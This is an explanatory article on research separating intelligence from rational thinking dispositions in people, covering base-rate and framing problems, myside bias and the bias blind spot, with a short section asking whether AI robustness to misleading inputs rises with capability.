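# Intelligence and Rational Thinking Dispositions in People, and What Their Separation Implies for AI Robustness

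## What do intelligence tests and tests of rational thinking measure?

Intelligence tests measure how well people solve mental problems when they are trying their hardest. Rational thinking means forming beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. Since the 1990s the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West have argued, with colleagues, that an intelligent person can still think irrationally much of the time, and that IQ tests therefore miss a large part of what most people mean by good thinking. Other psychologists believe intelligence and rationality overlap much more than that. The dispute also bears on artificial intelligence, where it matters whether a more capable system is harder to fool.

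John Allen Paulos, a mathematics professor at Temple University who wrote *Innumeracy*, came into some money early in 2000 and bought shares in WorldCom at $47. He bought more as the price rose, and more again when it had fallen to $30. In April 2002, with the price under $5, he was still persuading himself that another purchase made sense because it would lower his average cost. He sold just before the final collapse. *The story of a dot.com sucker* (Kay, 2003) quotes his explanation that he "searched for the good news, angles and analyses about the stock" while avoiding the gloomier signs. He called his loss "substantial" in *Crunching the Market's Numbers* (Chang, 2003) but would not give a figure.

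Losing the money doesn't by itself show bad reasoning. WorldCom was inflating its reported revenue, and careful investors lost money on it too. The one-sided search for evidence is the telling part, because Paulos knew better. His trading, he says in the Mail & Guardian's *How I didn’t make my millions* (2003), was "frighteningly disjointed from my professional life". He had the ability to weigh bad news about a company and for two years he mostly didn't use it. (He was also telling the story afterwards, with a book to sell, and one mathematician says nothing about how common this is.)

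Intelligence, in this literature, is whatever IQ-type tests measure. People who do well on one mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on quite different ones, such as completing a pattern of shapes. Charles Spearman reported this over a century ago, and the common factor behind the scores is called g. Stanovich and West (2014) concede in *What intelligence tests miss* that it is rare to find a mental process unrelated to g. Many papers refer to intelligence as "cognitive ability" and use a university admission score in place of an IQ score.

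Stanovich and West divide rational thinking into epistemic rationality, which is holding beliefs that match the available evidence, and instrumental rationality, which is taking the action that best serves one's goals given those beliefs. Researchers test both with problems whose correct answers come from logic, probability or decision theory. In one of Stanovich and West's examples, a virus infects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it detects every infection but also comes up positive for 5% of healthy people. When asked how likely it is that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has the virus, people most often answer 95%. But among 1,000 people there is one real case and there are about 50 false positives (5% of 999), so the chance is 1 in 51, or roughly 2%.

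People can get a base-rate problem wrong because they never learned to combine a test result with a base rate, or because they did learn but went with the first number that looked right. Stanovich and West count both as failures of rationality, and call the first a content problem and the second a processing problem. Their example of a processing problem is the bat-and-ball puzzle, which many students at elite universities get wrong. Tests of rational thinking therefore measure knowledge as well as habits of mind. This complicates comparisons with IQ, because quick learners will presumably have acquired more of the knowledge.

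Critics have long complained that such scoring is too quick to call people irrational, since a wrong answer may come from a momentary slip or a reasonable but different reading of the question. Stanovich and West answer that the errors are systematic, because some people reliably make more of them than others, which momentary slips wouldn't produce. Whether a different reading was reasonable has to be argued problem by problem.

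### What people can do and what they usually do

In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared supermarket cashiers' maximum speed at processing items with their usual speed. The correlation between the two was very low. A correlation coefficient is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures move together across people. At 0, a straight line through the data doesn't help predict one measure from the other, and at 1 it predicts it exactly. Squaring the coefficient gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, so measures with a correlation of .30 share 9% of their variation.

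Psychologists call the cashiers' top speed maximal performance and their everyday speed typical performance. *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), reports a moderate correlation of .42 between the two, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation unshared. The cashiers look like an extreme case by comparison. The meta-analysis also finds that ability is more strongly tied to maximal than to typical performance. These results are mostly about job performance, so applying them to reasoning is an analogy, though a fairly natural one. An IQ test is designed to measure maximal performance, since the examiner fixes the task and tells everyone to do their best. Paulos had no examiner doing this when he phoned his broker.

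A thinking disposition is how a person usually thinks, as opposed to how they can think when pressed. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) lists several, including gathering information before making up one's mind, looking for other points of view, matching the strength of an opinion to the strength of the evidence, and thinking about consequences before acting.

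Researchers mostly measure dispositions by questionnaire. The scale for actively open-minded thinking, or AOT, asks people how much they agree with statements such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs". A widely used version has 41 statements. Agreeing with some of them, such as "No one can talk me out of something I know is right", lowers the score. A second questionnaire measures need for cognition, the tendency to engage in and enjoy thinking. Its standard form has 18 statements, each rated from −4 to +4, so totals can range from −72 to 72. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave it to 365 Princeton undergraduates, whose scores ranged from −57 to 71. This suggests that even students at a very selective university differ widely in how much they like to think.

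The need for cognition and AOT scales measure different things and shouldn't be confused. Someone who loves hard thinking but uses it only to defend an opinion formed at seventeen would score high on need for cognition and low on AOT. Both scales are limited by their reliance on self-report, since people can easily say they are open-minded when they aren't.

### The three-part model

Stanovich's theory of how ability and disposition fit together divides the mind into three levels. The autonomous mind consists of processes that run automatically, quickly and without using working memory, such as recognising a face or feeling that a familiar company is safe. It supplies a default response. The algorithmic mind can suppress that response and work out a replacement, which is called override. To do this, it has to keep an imagined situation separate from the person's current beliefs. This separation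 is called decoupling, and it makes heavy demands on working memory. The reflective mind holds the person's goals and thinking dispositions, and it determines whether an override begins.

In Evans and Stanovich's version, fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, is a property of the algorithmic mind. It indicates how well someone can sustain an override once it has started. Thinking dispositions belong to the reflective mind, which starts the override. IQ test instructions prompt everyone to start one, so the score is unlikely to show who would have done so unprompted. On this account, Paulos had an excellent algorithmic mind, but his reflective mind seldom started an override when he was thinking about WorldCom.

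The model describes structure, so it can't show by itself how strongly intelligence and rationality are correlated. *Intelligence and Rationality* (2019), a handbook chapter, attributes their imperfect correlation to their different places in the model, but traits in different places can still rise and fall together, as height and shoe size do. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne (2021) treats the question as open because, on its face, rationality might just be fluid intelligence, since the problems on rationality tests are usually new to the people who take them. Stanovich and West put the correlation at about .20 to .35 for many reasoning tasks, and researchers dispute how much higher it is with better measurement.

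The account of the autonomous mind also has a problem. Evans and Stanovich's diagram shows few continuous differences between people at this level, so able reasoners should do better because they are better at overriding their first responses. Results from Thompson (2018) don't fit this well. People were given problems that set a stereotype against a statistic, and had to judge sometimes by belief and sometimes by probability. For people of high cognitive capacity, the statistic interfered when they were trying to judge by belief. For people of low capacity, the stereotype interfered when they were trying to judge by probability. If the able reasoners had to work out the probabilities slowly, the probabilities probably wouldn't have interfered with judgments that didn't need them. More likely, the probabilities had become intuitive for them, and at least part of their accuracy comes from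 better first responses. Evans and Stanovich do allow for right answers from the autonomous mind and biased ones from deliberate thought, so the finding is compatible with their three levels, but it weakens the case for linking intelligence to override alone.

### Scoring a bias

A single answer can show that someone got the virus problem wrong, but many biases can't be detected this way because no single answer is wrong by itself. Paulos attributed his buying as the price fell partly to a general human tendency to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. That tendency underlies the best-known framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently.

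In the classic problem, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other offers a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second version describes the same two programmes in terms of deaths. With one, 400 people die for certain. With the other, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. It is defensible to prefer either the certain option or the gamble, but not to let the wording decide between them.

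In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one version of the problem. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's first study, which used this design, 28% of the students chose the gamble when the problem was about lives saved, compared with 68% when it was about deaths. This 40-point gap measures bias in the group as a whole, because we can't tell whether a particular student who chose the gamble would also have chosen it under the other wording.

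There is no individual bias score to correlate with IQ, so researchers have to check whether the gap between versions shrinks as ability rises. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the share choosing the gamble rises from 25% in one version to 70% in the other among the less able half of a sample, and from 30% to 50% among the more able half. The gaps are 45 and 20 points, so the more able half is less biased. Statisticians call this an interaction between ability and wording. An overall difference in how often the two halves choose the gamble would not measure bias. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's data, students high in need for cognition chose the gamble a little less often overall, 44% against 50%, but this difference reflects their taste for risk rather than their resistance to framing.

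LeBoeuf and Shafir tested whether framing effects varied with need for cognition, which is a disposition and not intelligence, on seven framing problems. They found no such interaction on any of them, but interactions are hard to detect. By a rough calculation, with the 234 students who answered the disease problem, the framing effect would have had to differ by about 20 points or more between students high and low in need for cognition to stand out from chance. A score they computed for each student is more persuasive. It counted how often the student chose the way the wording pushed, across all the problems that student answered, and its correlation with need for cognition was .02.

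In a within-subjects design, each person sees both versions, so researchers can score each person as consistent or inconsistent and compare that score directly with any trait. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's second study, 292 Princeton students saw both wordings of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart and with the programmes renamed. This time, students high in need for cognition were consistent more often (79%) than students low in it (65%).

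Yet when LeBoeuf and Shafir compared only the first answer each of these students gave, as in a between-subjects study, the framing effect appeared (25% versus 57%) and was no smaller among students high in need for cognition. Those students were better at noticing that they had already answered the problem when they saw it again, and at sticking to their first answer. In another study that LeBoeuf and Shafir cite, participants saw the two versions a week apart, and need for cognition no longer predicted consistency.

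So the same trait can appear to protect people from a bias or to have no effect, depending on whether the design reveals which bias is being tested. Stanovich and West report a similar pattern for intelligence, with several classic biases quite independent of it in between-subjects designs. Which design deserves more weight depends on the purpose. The between-subjects result seems the better guide to behaviour outside the laboratory, because people rarely face the same choice in two different wordings within a short time.

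### Why ask this about AI?

Evans and Stanovich distinguish benign environments, where quick automatic responses mostly serve people well, from hostile ones. An environment can become hostile when others, such as advertisers or designers of supermarket floors, learn which cues trigger automatic responses and arrange those cues for their own profit. In hostile environments, people benefit from being able to override their automatic responses without being prompted.

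AI systems increasingly work in hostile environments of this kind. A language model reads web pages, messages and users' assertions, and someone may have written any of them to mislead it. Most of what people know about a model's capability, meaning its general performance across benchmarks, comes from tests that state the task and score the answer, much as an IQ test does. Robustness, the model's resistance to inputs meant to mislead or manipulate it, is closer to typical performance, because the model isn't told which inputs are misleading. If robustness improves along with capability, developers can expect the problem to shrink as their models improve. If it improves only when they train for it specifically, a rising benchmark score is no evidence that a model is safe from manipulation, and may create false confidence. Whether the human evidence gives any reason to expect one outcome over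 the other depends on how well the separation between intelligence and rational thinking holds up in people, and on whether any of it should carry over to machines that learn very differently.

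## Are more intelligent people less biased towards their own side?

More intelligent people are mostly no less biased towards their own side. Myside bias is the tendency to evaluate evidence, produce arguments and test hypotheses in ways that favour one's existing opinions, as Paulos did when he looked for good news about WorldCom. Its relation to intelligence is unusually weak for a bias. In *The Bias That Divides Us* (Quillette, 2020), Stanovich blames myside bias for much of the political division that other commentators attribute to a "post-truth" society. He argues that people still believe in truth, but selectively.

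No single experiment could establish that intelligence is uncorrelated with bias towards one's own side, because a poor measure can hide a correlation. The case is fairly strong, though, because researchers have found much the same thing with quite different methods.

### Producing arguments

In the simplest method, people write down their thoughts on a disputed question, and judges count the arguments for and against each person's own view. Perkins (2019), in *Learning to reason*, reports a series of such experiments, which seem to date from the 1980s (one question was about a nuclear freeze). In one of them, 20 high-school students gave an average of 3.5 arguments for their own side and 0.7 for the other. Their scores on a short IQ test correlated .53 with the number of own-side arguments. The correlation with other-side arguments was −.18, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small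 a sample.

Perkins also studied 99 college, graduate and law students and found the same pattern, with correlations of .37 for own-side arguments and −.08 for other-side ones. The correlations were similar for judges' ratings of quality (.39 and .10). A group of 36 high-school students showed no significant relation either way, and Perkins has no explanation for this. But with only 36 people, a correlation must reach about .33 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a real correlation.

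Perkins concludes that the more intelligent students were somewhat more biased, because they put their intelligence into "buttressing their own case". Suppose a more intelligent student gives four arguments for her view and one against, while a less intelligent student gives two for and one against. The first student is more one-sided because she gives more arguments for her own view, but she gives just as many against it as the second.

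The shortage of other-side arguments had little to do with the students' ability to think of them. When an interviewer pressed the 20 high-school students with general prompts that mentioned nothing specific to the issue, they added 4.9 other-side arguments on average, and their overall lists came close to an even balance. Only three of the 20 changed their position. During this prompting, the correlation between IQ and other-side arguments was .40, which isn't significant with 20 people but hints that ability may help people argue against themselves once they are asked to.

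Perkins also tested students before and after various courses. Two semesters of high-school debate added an average of one own-side argument and no other-side arguments, even though the instruction stressed both sides of the case. A 16-lesson course in which students practised finding reasons against their own position added 1.1 other-side arguments. Practice in arguing evidently doesn't make people more even-handed unless they specifically practise considering the other side.

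In *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task* (2003), Toplak and Stanovich asked 112 undergraduates from the start to list arguments for and against on three issues, without warning them that anyone would compare the two lists. One issue was whether students should pay the full cost of their university education. According to the problem, this was $12,000 a year, of which students paid about $3,500 and taxpayers the rest. The students wrote more arguments for their own position, and the size of the imbalance did not correlate with cognitive ability. Unlike Perkins's abler students, the abler ones here weren't more one-sided, possibly because they were asked for both sides.

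The number of arguments people give doesn't show how good those arguments are. In a 2005 study, Sá, Kelley, Ho and Stanovich asked people for their theories about the causes of social problems, such as why criminals reoffend, then asked for evidence supporting and refuting those theories and scored the kinds of evidence they offered. People of high and low intelligence offered a very similar mix.

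### Judging other people's evidence

Someone who can't think of opposing arguments might still recognise a good one when they read it. Paul Klaczynski and colleagues tested something close to this in several studies from 1997 onwards, by describing flawed experiments to people and asking them to criticise the reasoning. People were harsher about experiments whose conclusions didn't suit their opinions than about those whose conclusions did.

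Readers with higher verbal ability wrote better critiques of experiments with both congenial and uncongenial conclusions, but the gap between their treatment of the two was no smaller than it was for other readers. This is better evidence that verbal ability doesn't reduce bias than a lack of correlation alone would be. Verbal ability did affect the quality of the critiques, so the task was capable of detecting its effects.

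After studying how people judge flawed experiments, Stanovich and West studied how they judge arguments about abortion. They asked participants to grade the reasoning that several students had supposedly given aloud. Some of the reasoning was entirely for or against abortion, and some contained an equal number of points on each side. Experts had judged the arguments to be about equally strong. In three experiments with over 1,200 participants, people gave higher grades to arguments for their own side. They also preferred one-sided arguments to balanced ones, whichever side the argument took. Neither tendency was weaker among people of higher cognitive ability. Arguments about lowering the drinking age produced similar results.

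Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, describes three more recent experiments in which people's existing beliefs about a political topic affected their ratings of an argument more than its quality did.

### Beliefs that go with who people are

People asked to grade arguments about abortion may suspect that their fairness is being tested. In 2007 Stanovich and West tried to avoid this. They recorded each student's sex, whether they smoked, how much they drank and how religious they were, then asked for their opinions on disputed factual claims related to each trait. Smokers were less likely than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. Heavier drinkers were less likely to accept that drinking carries health risks, and more religious students were more likely to think that religion makes people honest.

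Myside bias in this design is the gap between two groups' average answers. As with the framing problems, if intelligence reduces the bias, the gap should narrow as ability rises. Eight such comparisons, from two experiments with 1,484 students, showed very little sign of narrowing. Thinking dispositions also made little difference. Stanovich and West also looked at 15 opinions on which they had found a myside bias, including whether the invasion of Iraq had made Americans safer. The bias was not smaller in the higher-ability group on any of them.

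These gaps could also arise because beliefs influence which group people join. A student who doubts that second-hand smoke does much harm, for example, may be more willing to take up smoking. We also can't tell from the gap whether smokers play down the danger or non-smokers exaggerate it. Random assignment avoids both problems, and Stanovich and West used it in their best-known test.

### The dangerous car

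Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, had one group of American students read that, according to the US Department of Transportation, a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. They also read that the department was considering recommending a ban on its sale. Answering on a six-point scale, 78.4% of the students thought the United States should ban the car, and 73.7% thought it shouldn't be allowed on American streets like other cars.

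A second group read the same facts with the countries reversed. The dangerous car was the Ford Explorer, whose real accident figure both versions used, and Germany's transport department was considering the ban. In this group, 51.4% thought Germany should ban the car, and 39.2% thought Germans should keep it off their streets. Support for a ban was 27 points lower when the car was American, and support for keeping it off the streets was more than 34 points lower.

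Each student read one randomly assigned version, so the two groups should have had similar prior knowledge and beliefs. Students had no reason to think about how they would have judged the other version. Under these conditions, the bias was not associated with intelligence. Students above the median in ability were as likely to show it as students below.

The two versions differ in more than the car's nationality. One names a familiar model, which many of the students had probably ridden in, and the other mentions only "a particular German car". People may find it easier to ban a car they can't picture, which could explain part of the 27-point difference. That would be a different bias, but the more able students were no better at resisting it.

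The 2013 review *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, by Stanovich, West and Toplak, concludes that in ordinary situations, the size of people's bias towards their own side has very little relation to their intelligence. More intelligent people show less bias in some experiments that tell participants to set their beliefs aside, as in certain logic problems, but people rarely get such instructions outside a courtroom.

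### Outside the university

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a student, and students' narrow range of ability tends to shrink correlations. That wouldn't easily explain why several of the correlations were zero, but results from ordinary adults are more convincing.

Kahan and colleagues claimed in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* that the people best with numbers became the most politically polarised when they interpreted data on gun control. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested this in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, a replication with its analysis preregistered (fixed in advance). They gave similar data to 2,355 Americans, who were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read it correctly when the answer suited their politics, regardless of their numeracy. More numerate people read the data more accurately whether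 or not it suited their politics. This nationally representative sample showed the same pattern that Klaczynski had found with verbal ability.

Numeracy is narrower than intelligence, but a study that also measured vocabulary had no more encouraging results. PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* describes a survey that followed 1,267 US residents between February and July 2020, as the pandemic became a partisan issue. People with higher cognitive ability were more polarised. Polarisation isn't quite the same as bias, though, since abler people may follow the news more closely and so learn sooner what others in their party think.

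Some own-side errors may come from avoiding effort. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave British adults a table of numbers about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had raised or lowered support for extremism. Reading the table correctly required working out proportions, and people were more accurate when the correct answer agreed with their ideology. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly. In a second experiment, the table included the percentages, and the bias shrank substantially. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that people fall back on what they already believe when the sums look laborious. Avoiding effort doesn't fully explain the bias, because people who find sums easy would then be less biased, and Stagnaro and colleagues found that they aren't.

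### What does predict the bias

A person's opinion on a topic predicts how biased they will be towards their own side better than their intelligence does. In the experiments on abortion and the drinking age, the size of the bias depended on what opinion people held and how strongly they held it.

People also aren't very consistent across topics in how much they favour their own side. Someone who is very one-sided about abortion won't necessarily be one-sided about tuition fees. But some beliefs reliably produce more bias than others in the people who hold them. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, suggest that it may be a mistake to think of some people as more mysided than others, and that beliefs differ in how strongly they resist contrary ideas. This fits the results on intelligence. If intelligence protected people from this bias on every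 topic, studies would find the same people fair-minded more consistently than they do.

The evidence on myside bias fits less well with the idea that a good thinking disposition is the remedy. Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) is practically defined as the opposite of myside bias, yet Toplak and Stanovich found no correlation between AOT scores and how one-sided their students' arguments were. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* describes a similar null result from Macpherson and Stanovich, who compared AOT and need for cognition with the number of arguments people produced for and against their own opinions. In one study, liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores were further apart on climate change than those with low scores, although a later study didn't find this. Stanovich, who helped develop the scale, calls the results "disconcerting", and the overview *Metareasoning* still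 treats them as a puzzle.

Stanovich and Toplak offer two explanations. In many myside experiments, nothing alerts people to a conflict between their opinion and good reasoning, so open-minded people aren't prompted to use their open-mindedness. Alternatively, they notice the conflict, but the belief matters too much to them to give up. The wording of the questionnaire could also explain the result. People who agree that beliefs should change with new evidence may be thinking of minor beliefs, such as which supermarket has the better deli counter. They may be less willing to agree that new evidence could show they voted for the wrong candidate.

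The results for intellectual humility, or recognising that one's beliefs might be wrong, are more promising but inconsistent. Bowes, Costello and colleagues (2022), in *Stepping Outside the Echo Chamber*, tested two community samples of 498 and 477 people on several measures of political bias. In one measure, described by Dolan (2022) in *Greater intellectual humility is associated with reduced political myside bias*, participants chose which of two students should receive a $30,000 scholarship. One student led the Young Republicans and the other led the Young Democrats, and the student from the party the participant opposed always had better grades. Intellectually humbler participants were more likely to choose based on grades. They were also more likely to judge candidates from both parties equally for flip-flopping, and to pick news articles that contradicted their own views. These links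 held for participants on both the left and the right.

In one of the humility questionnaires, people report whether they are open to revising their "important beliefs", not trivial ones. But someone who wants to appear fair could still both claim humility and take care to treat the candidates evenly. Bowes, writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, leaves it open whether humility causes the lower bias. The samples also didn't deliberately include political extremists.

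Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, didn't find the link. In two preregistered studies, one on political claims and one on COVID-19 vaccines, people judged whether statements were true. The studies separated three reasons for believing a false statement. A person may be bad at telling true claims from false ones, too ready to accept claims of any kind, or readier to accept congenial claims, which is myside bias. People with higher AOT scores were better at telling true from false, as were people who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which is checking and correcting a tempting wrong answer. But none of the 15 traits in the studies, including intellectual humility, had a robust relation to myside bias.

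One research group measured how people choose a scholarship winner or an article to read, and the other measured how they judge whether a statement is true. Humility might affect only one of these. So far, it seems to be linked to less bias in some political judgments, but it hasn't been shown to protect against bias in general. Knowledge of the subject may help too. In *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, a 2026 study, students who knew more about a topic and better understood how science works gave more balanced attention to the two sides while reading and wrote more balanced arguments afterwards.

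### Is it irrational to favour one's own side?

There is a respectable case, however, that this bias often isn't a fault, because it is sensible to be suspicious of a report that contradicts something you have good reason to believe. *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation* sets out a Bayesian model, one based on the rules for updating probabilities, in which it is rational under certain conditions to overrate arguments for your own side and underrate arguments against it.

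A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose Ana is 90% sure, on good evidence, that a food additive is safe. She reads about a new study of it. She reckons that half of such studies are sound. To keep the sums simple, a sound study always gets the right answer and an unsound one is a coin toss. If the study reports that the additive is unsafe, how likely is it to be sound? A sound study would report this only if the additive really were unsafe, which Ana gives a 10% chance. An unsound study would report it half the time. So the probability that the study is sound is

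(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or about 17%.

If the study had reported that the additive was safe, the 0.1 would become 0.9, and the answer would be 0.45 ÷ 0.70, or about 64%. Ana therefore trusts a study that agrees with her much more than one that used the same methods and disagrees. A psychologist would score this as myside bias, even though she has followed the rules of probability exactly.

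The same rules require her confidence that the additive is safe to fall from 90% to 75% after the unfavourable study. It would be a mistake to dismiss the study as probably unsound and stay at 90%. The calculation also doesn't test whether her initial 90% was justified. Someone who was 90% sure for no good reason would get the same 17%, and would distrust good studies as a result.

So a lot depends on where the prior opinion came from. Stanovich, who has written a book on myside bias with the same title as his essay, now accepts that psychologists were too quick to call it irrational. He and Toplak draw on the psychologist Robert Abelson's distinction between testable and distal beliefs. An example of a testable belief is that health care is the second largest item in the US federal budget, which anyone can look up. A distal belief, such as the belief that Americans spend too much on health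 care, usually comes from a person's values or general outlook, and facts can strengthen or weaken it but can't verify it. Distal beliefs can become convictions, which people hold with emotion and feel an urge to defend.

Stanovich and Toplak argue that myside bias concerns convictions of this sort. This weakens the Bayesian defence but doesn't remove it. Ana's 90% came from evidence about the additive, so she was entitled to use it to judge a new study. Someone is much less entitled to use a conviction they took over from their parents and never tested. Stanovich and Toplak also cite a finding that the closer a belief was to a conviction, the worse people were at judging how well they could argue for it. They almost always thought they could give good arguments, but they couldn't.

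In three recent studies, people high in intellectual humility, AOT and need for cognition showed more myside bias (Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson, 2025, *Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking*, a conference poster). The same people were more accurate when they evaluated arguments for their own side. Han and colleagues take this to mean that the bias can come from careful earlier thought based on personal values. That may well be true of some people, but someone who judges arguments for their own side accurately may still be unfair to opposing ones, and defending the bias as good thinking requires accuracy about both. The result also conflicts with what Bowes and colleagues found for humility, and a poster abstract isn't enough to settle which is right.

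The dispute affects how to interpret the results on intelligence. If most myside bias were sound inference from good evidence, we would have no reason to expect intelligent people to show less of it, and its independence from intelligence wouldn't be a failure of rationality. This is a serious objection to the studies of smokers and drinkers, and to some extent to those on abortion, where people may have thought hard about the question for years. It is a much weaker objection to the car experiment, because the students saw the same accident figure from the same government department in both versions and had no obvious evidence that would make an American car safer for Germans than a German car for Americans.

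## Do more intelligent people see their own biases more clearly?

More intelligent people are no better than others at seeing their own biases. They may even be slightly more likely to rate themselves as less prone to a bias than other people, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. This blind spot matters because someone who can't avoid a bias might still compensate for it, for example by getting a second opinion, but only if they suspect they have it.

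### How researchers score the blind spot

Researchers describe a bias in neutral terms, then ask people how much they show it themselves and how much the average person does. The score is their rating of the average person minus their rating of themselves. One standard item describes the halo effect, in which good looks lead people to think too well of someone's character or ability. Someone who rates the average American 6 out of 7 on this tendency and themselves 4 gets a score of 2.

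*Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) built a scale from 14 items like this one, averaging the differences between people's ratings of the average American and of themselves. On the halo item, the first 172 participants rated the average American 5.89 and themselves 4.16, a blind spot of 1.73. Scores on the full scale were quite stable, correlating at .80 across two sittings eight days apart. In a larger group of 661 people, the average score was 1.48, and only one person clearly rated themselves as more biased than the average American.

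When people compare their own bias with that of the typical member of their group, a positive average blind spot score means that the group has made a mistake, because accurate self-ratings would average out to the same figure as accurate ratings of the typical member. But one person's positive score doesn't show that the person is wrong, since some people really are less biased than average. This is a problem for every study that correlates the blind spot with intelligence, because those studies depend on individual scores.

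### Why people overlook their own biases

*The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) first reported that people see themselves as less biased than others. It asked 24 Stanford students to rate susceptibility to eight biases on a nine-point scale, and they gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Stanford students might reasonably expect to think more clearly than the average American, so another 30 students compared themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank (5.05 against 5.85) but remained, although it was statistically clear for only four of the eight individual biases. Travellers waiting at San Francisco airport also rated themselves as less biased than the other travellers. A much later replication gave the original findings "reasonable support", according to *The Psychologist*.

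Telling people about a bias did little to help them see it in themselves. Pronin and colleagues asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them rated themselves better than average. After reading that most people do this, the students said how an accurate, objective measure would rate them. Of the 79, only 24% accepted that their ratings had been too flattering, while 63% stood by their ratings and 13% thought they had been too modest.

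In a later review, Pronin (2007) names two main causes besides the general wish to think well of oneself. One is reliance on introspection. When people wonder whether a colleague's looks have affected their opinion of his work, they search their own thoughts, find no sign of bias because it mostly operates unconsciously, and conclude that they were fair. They can't search anyone else's thoughts, so they judge other people by their behaviour, where bias is easier to spot. The other cause is the belief that one sees the world as it is, which psychologists call naive realism. People who believe this tend to assume that those who disagree with them are biased.

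Both explanations imply that the blind spot should disappear for failings that people can easily notice in themselves. Consistent with this, Pronin and colleagues found that students thought they were at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take).

Vanity could produce a similar pattern, because biases that are hard to notice also tend to be embarrassing. In the airport survey, the gap between how people rated themselves and how they rated others correlated .70 with how badly a bias reflects on someone and −.42 with how easily people become aware of it. Pronin and colleagues couldn't separate the two influences and concluded that they reinforce each other.

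But vanity doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Scopelliti and colleagues asked 156 people to compare their abilities with other people's. Those with larger blind spots rated themselves higher at using a computer mouse and copying text, but lower at juggling and programming. Someone who just wanted to look good would have no reason to give themselves lower ratings for juggling and programming. The pattern would fit people who look mainly at their own performance and forget that nearly everyone finds a mouse easy and juggling hard.

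The evidence that introspection explains the bias blind spot is weaker than it once looked. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, asked 404 adults how they had rated themselves and others. In an earlier study, people had reported relying mainly on introspection to judge themselves and on general human behaviour to judge others. Mandel's participants said they relied more on general behaviour in both cases, though by a smaller margin when judging themselves. Those who reported using introspection more for themselves than for others tended to have larger blind spots, but the correlation was only .11. Still, people may not know how they reached a judgment, so their reports aren't a very good test of the theory.

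### Ability and the size of the blind spot

West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, found that more intelligent people had slightly larger blind spots about their own biases. They asked university students how prone they were to classic cognitive biases compared with the average student at their university. These biases included anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it.

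Students with larger blind spots had higher scores on the SAT, the American university admission test, and on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. They also scored higher on need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking (AOT). *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports correlations between .10 and .26. These are small, but the one for AOT counts against the idea that a good thinking disposition brings self-knowledge, because students with high AOT scores were, if anything, more inclined to see bias as something other students had.

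The correlations West and colleagues found concern people's opinions about how biased they are. On the biases themselves, the abler students did about as well as the others or slightly better. West and colleagues also note that most of the biases psychologists study are either weaker in abler people or unrelated to ability. Jonah Lehrer's New Yorker article, "Why smart people are stupid", wrongly presented the study as evidence that intelligence makes people more biased. The LessWrong discussion is mostly about how the press reported the study.

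Scopelliti and colleagues got different results with their own scale. Of the 559 people they asked for SAT scores, 248 gave them. The blind spot correlated .10 with verbal scores, which wasn't significant, and −.13 with maths scores. Among 101 people who took a longer version of the CRT, the correlation was −.23. The maths and CRT results conflict with West's, since they suggest that people who reason well have slightly smaller blind spots. The verbal result doesn't really conflict with West's, because a correlation of .10 in a sample of 248 is compatible with a true value from about −.02 to .22.

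Mandel and colleagues suspected the type of bias might explain the disagreement, because West's team had asked about cognitive biases and Scopelliti's mostly about social ones. They were also wary of SAT scores that people report from memory. Someone who remembers their score as higher than it was may also underestimate their own biases, and this alone could create a positive correlation.

They therefore gave 653 Canadian and American adults a short ability test, with problems such as completing a number series and rotating shapes, and measured the blind spot with Scopelliti's items. The correlation between ability and the blind spot was .20. It was .20 again in a second experiment, in which 404 adults took a slightly longer ability test and rated six biases, four of them cognitive. So the type of bias probably doesn't explain why Scopelliti's results differed. People remembering their scores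 too generously can't explain the positive correlation either, because they took these ability tests during the experiments. A correlation of .20 means that ability and the blind spot share only 4% of their variation.

The two experiments agree closely on the overall blind spot score, but less closely on the separate ratings that make it up. The table gives the correlations Mandel and colleagues found with each rating.

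| | Blind spot | Rating of self | Rating of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, experiment 1 | .20 | −.17 | −.02 |
| Ability, experiment 2 | .20 | .01 | .20 |
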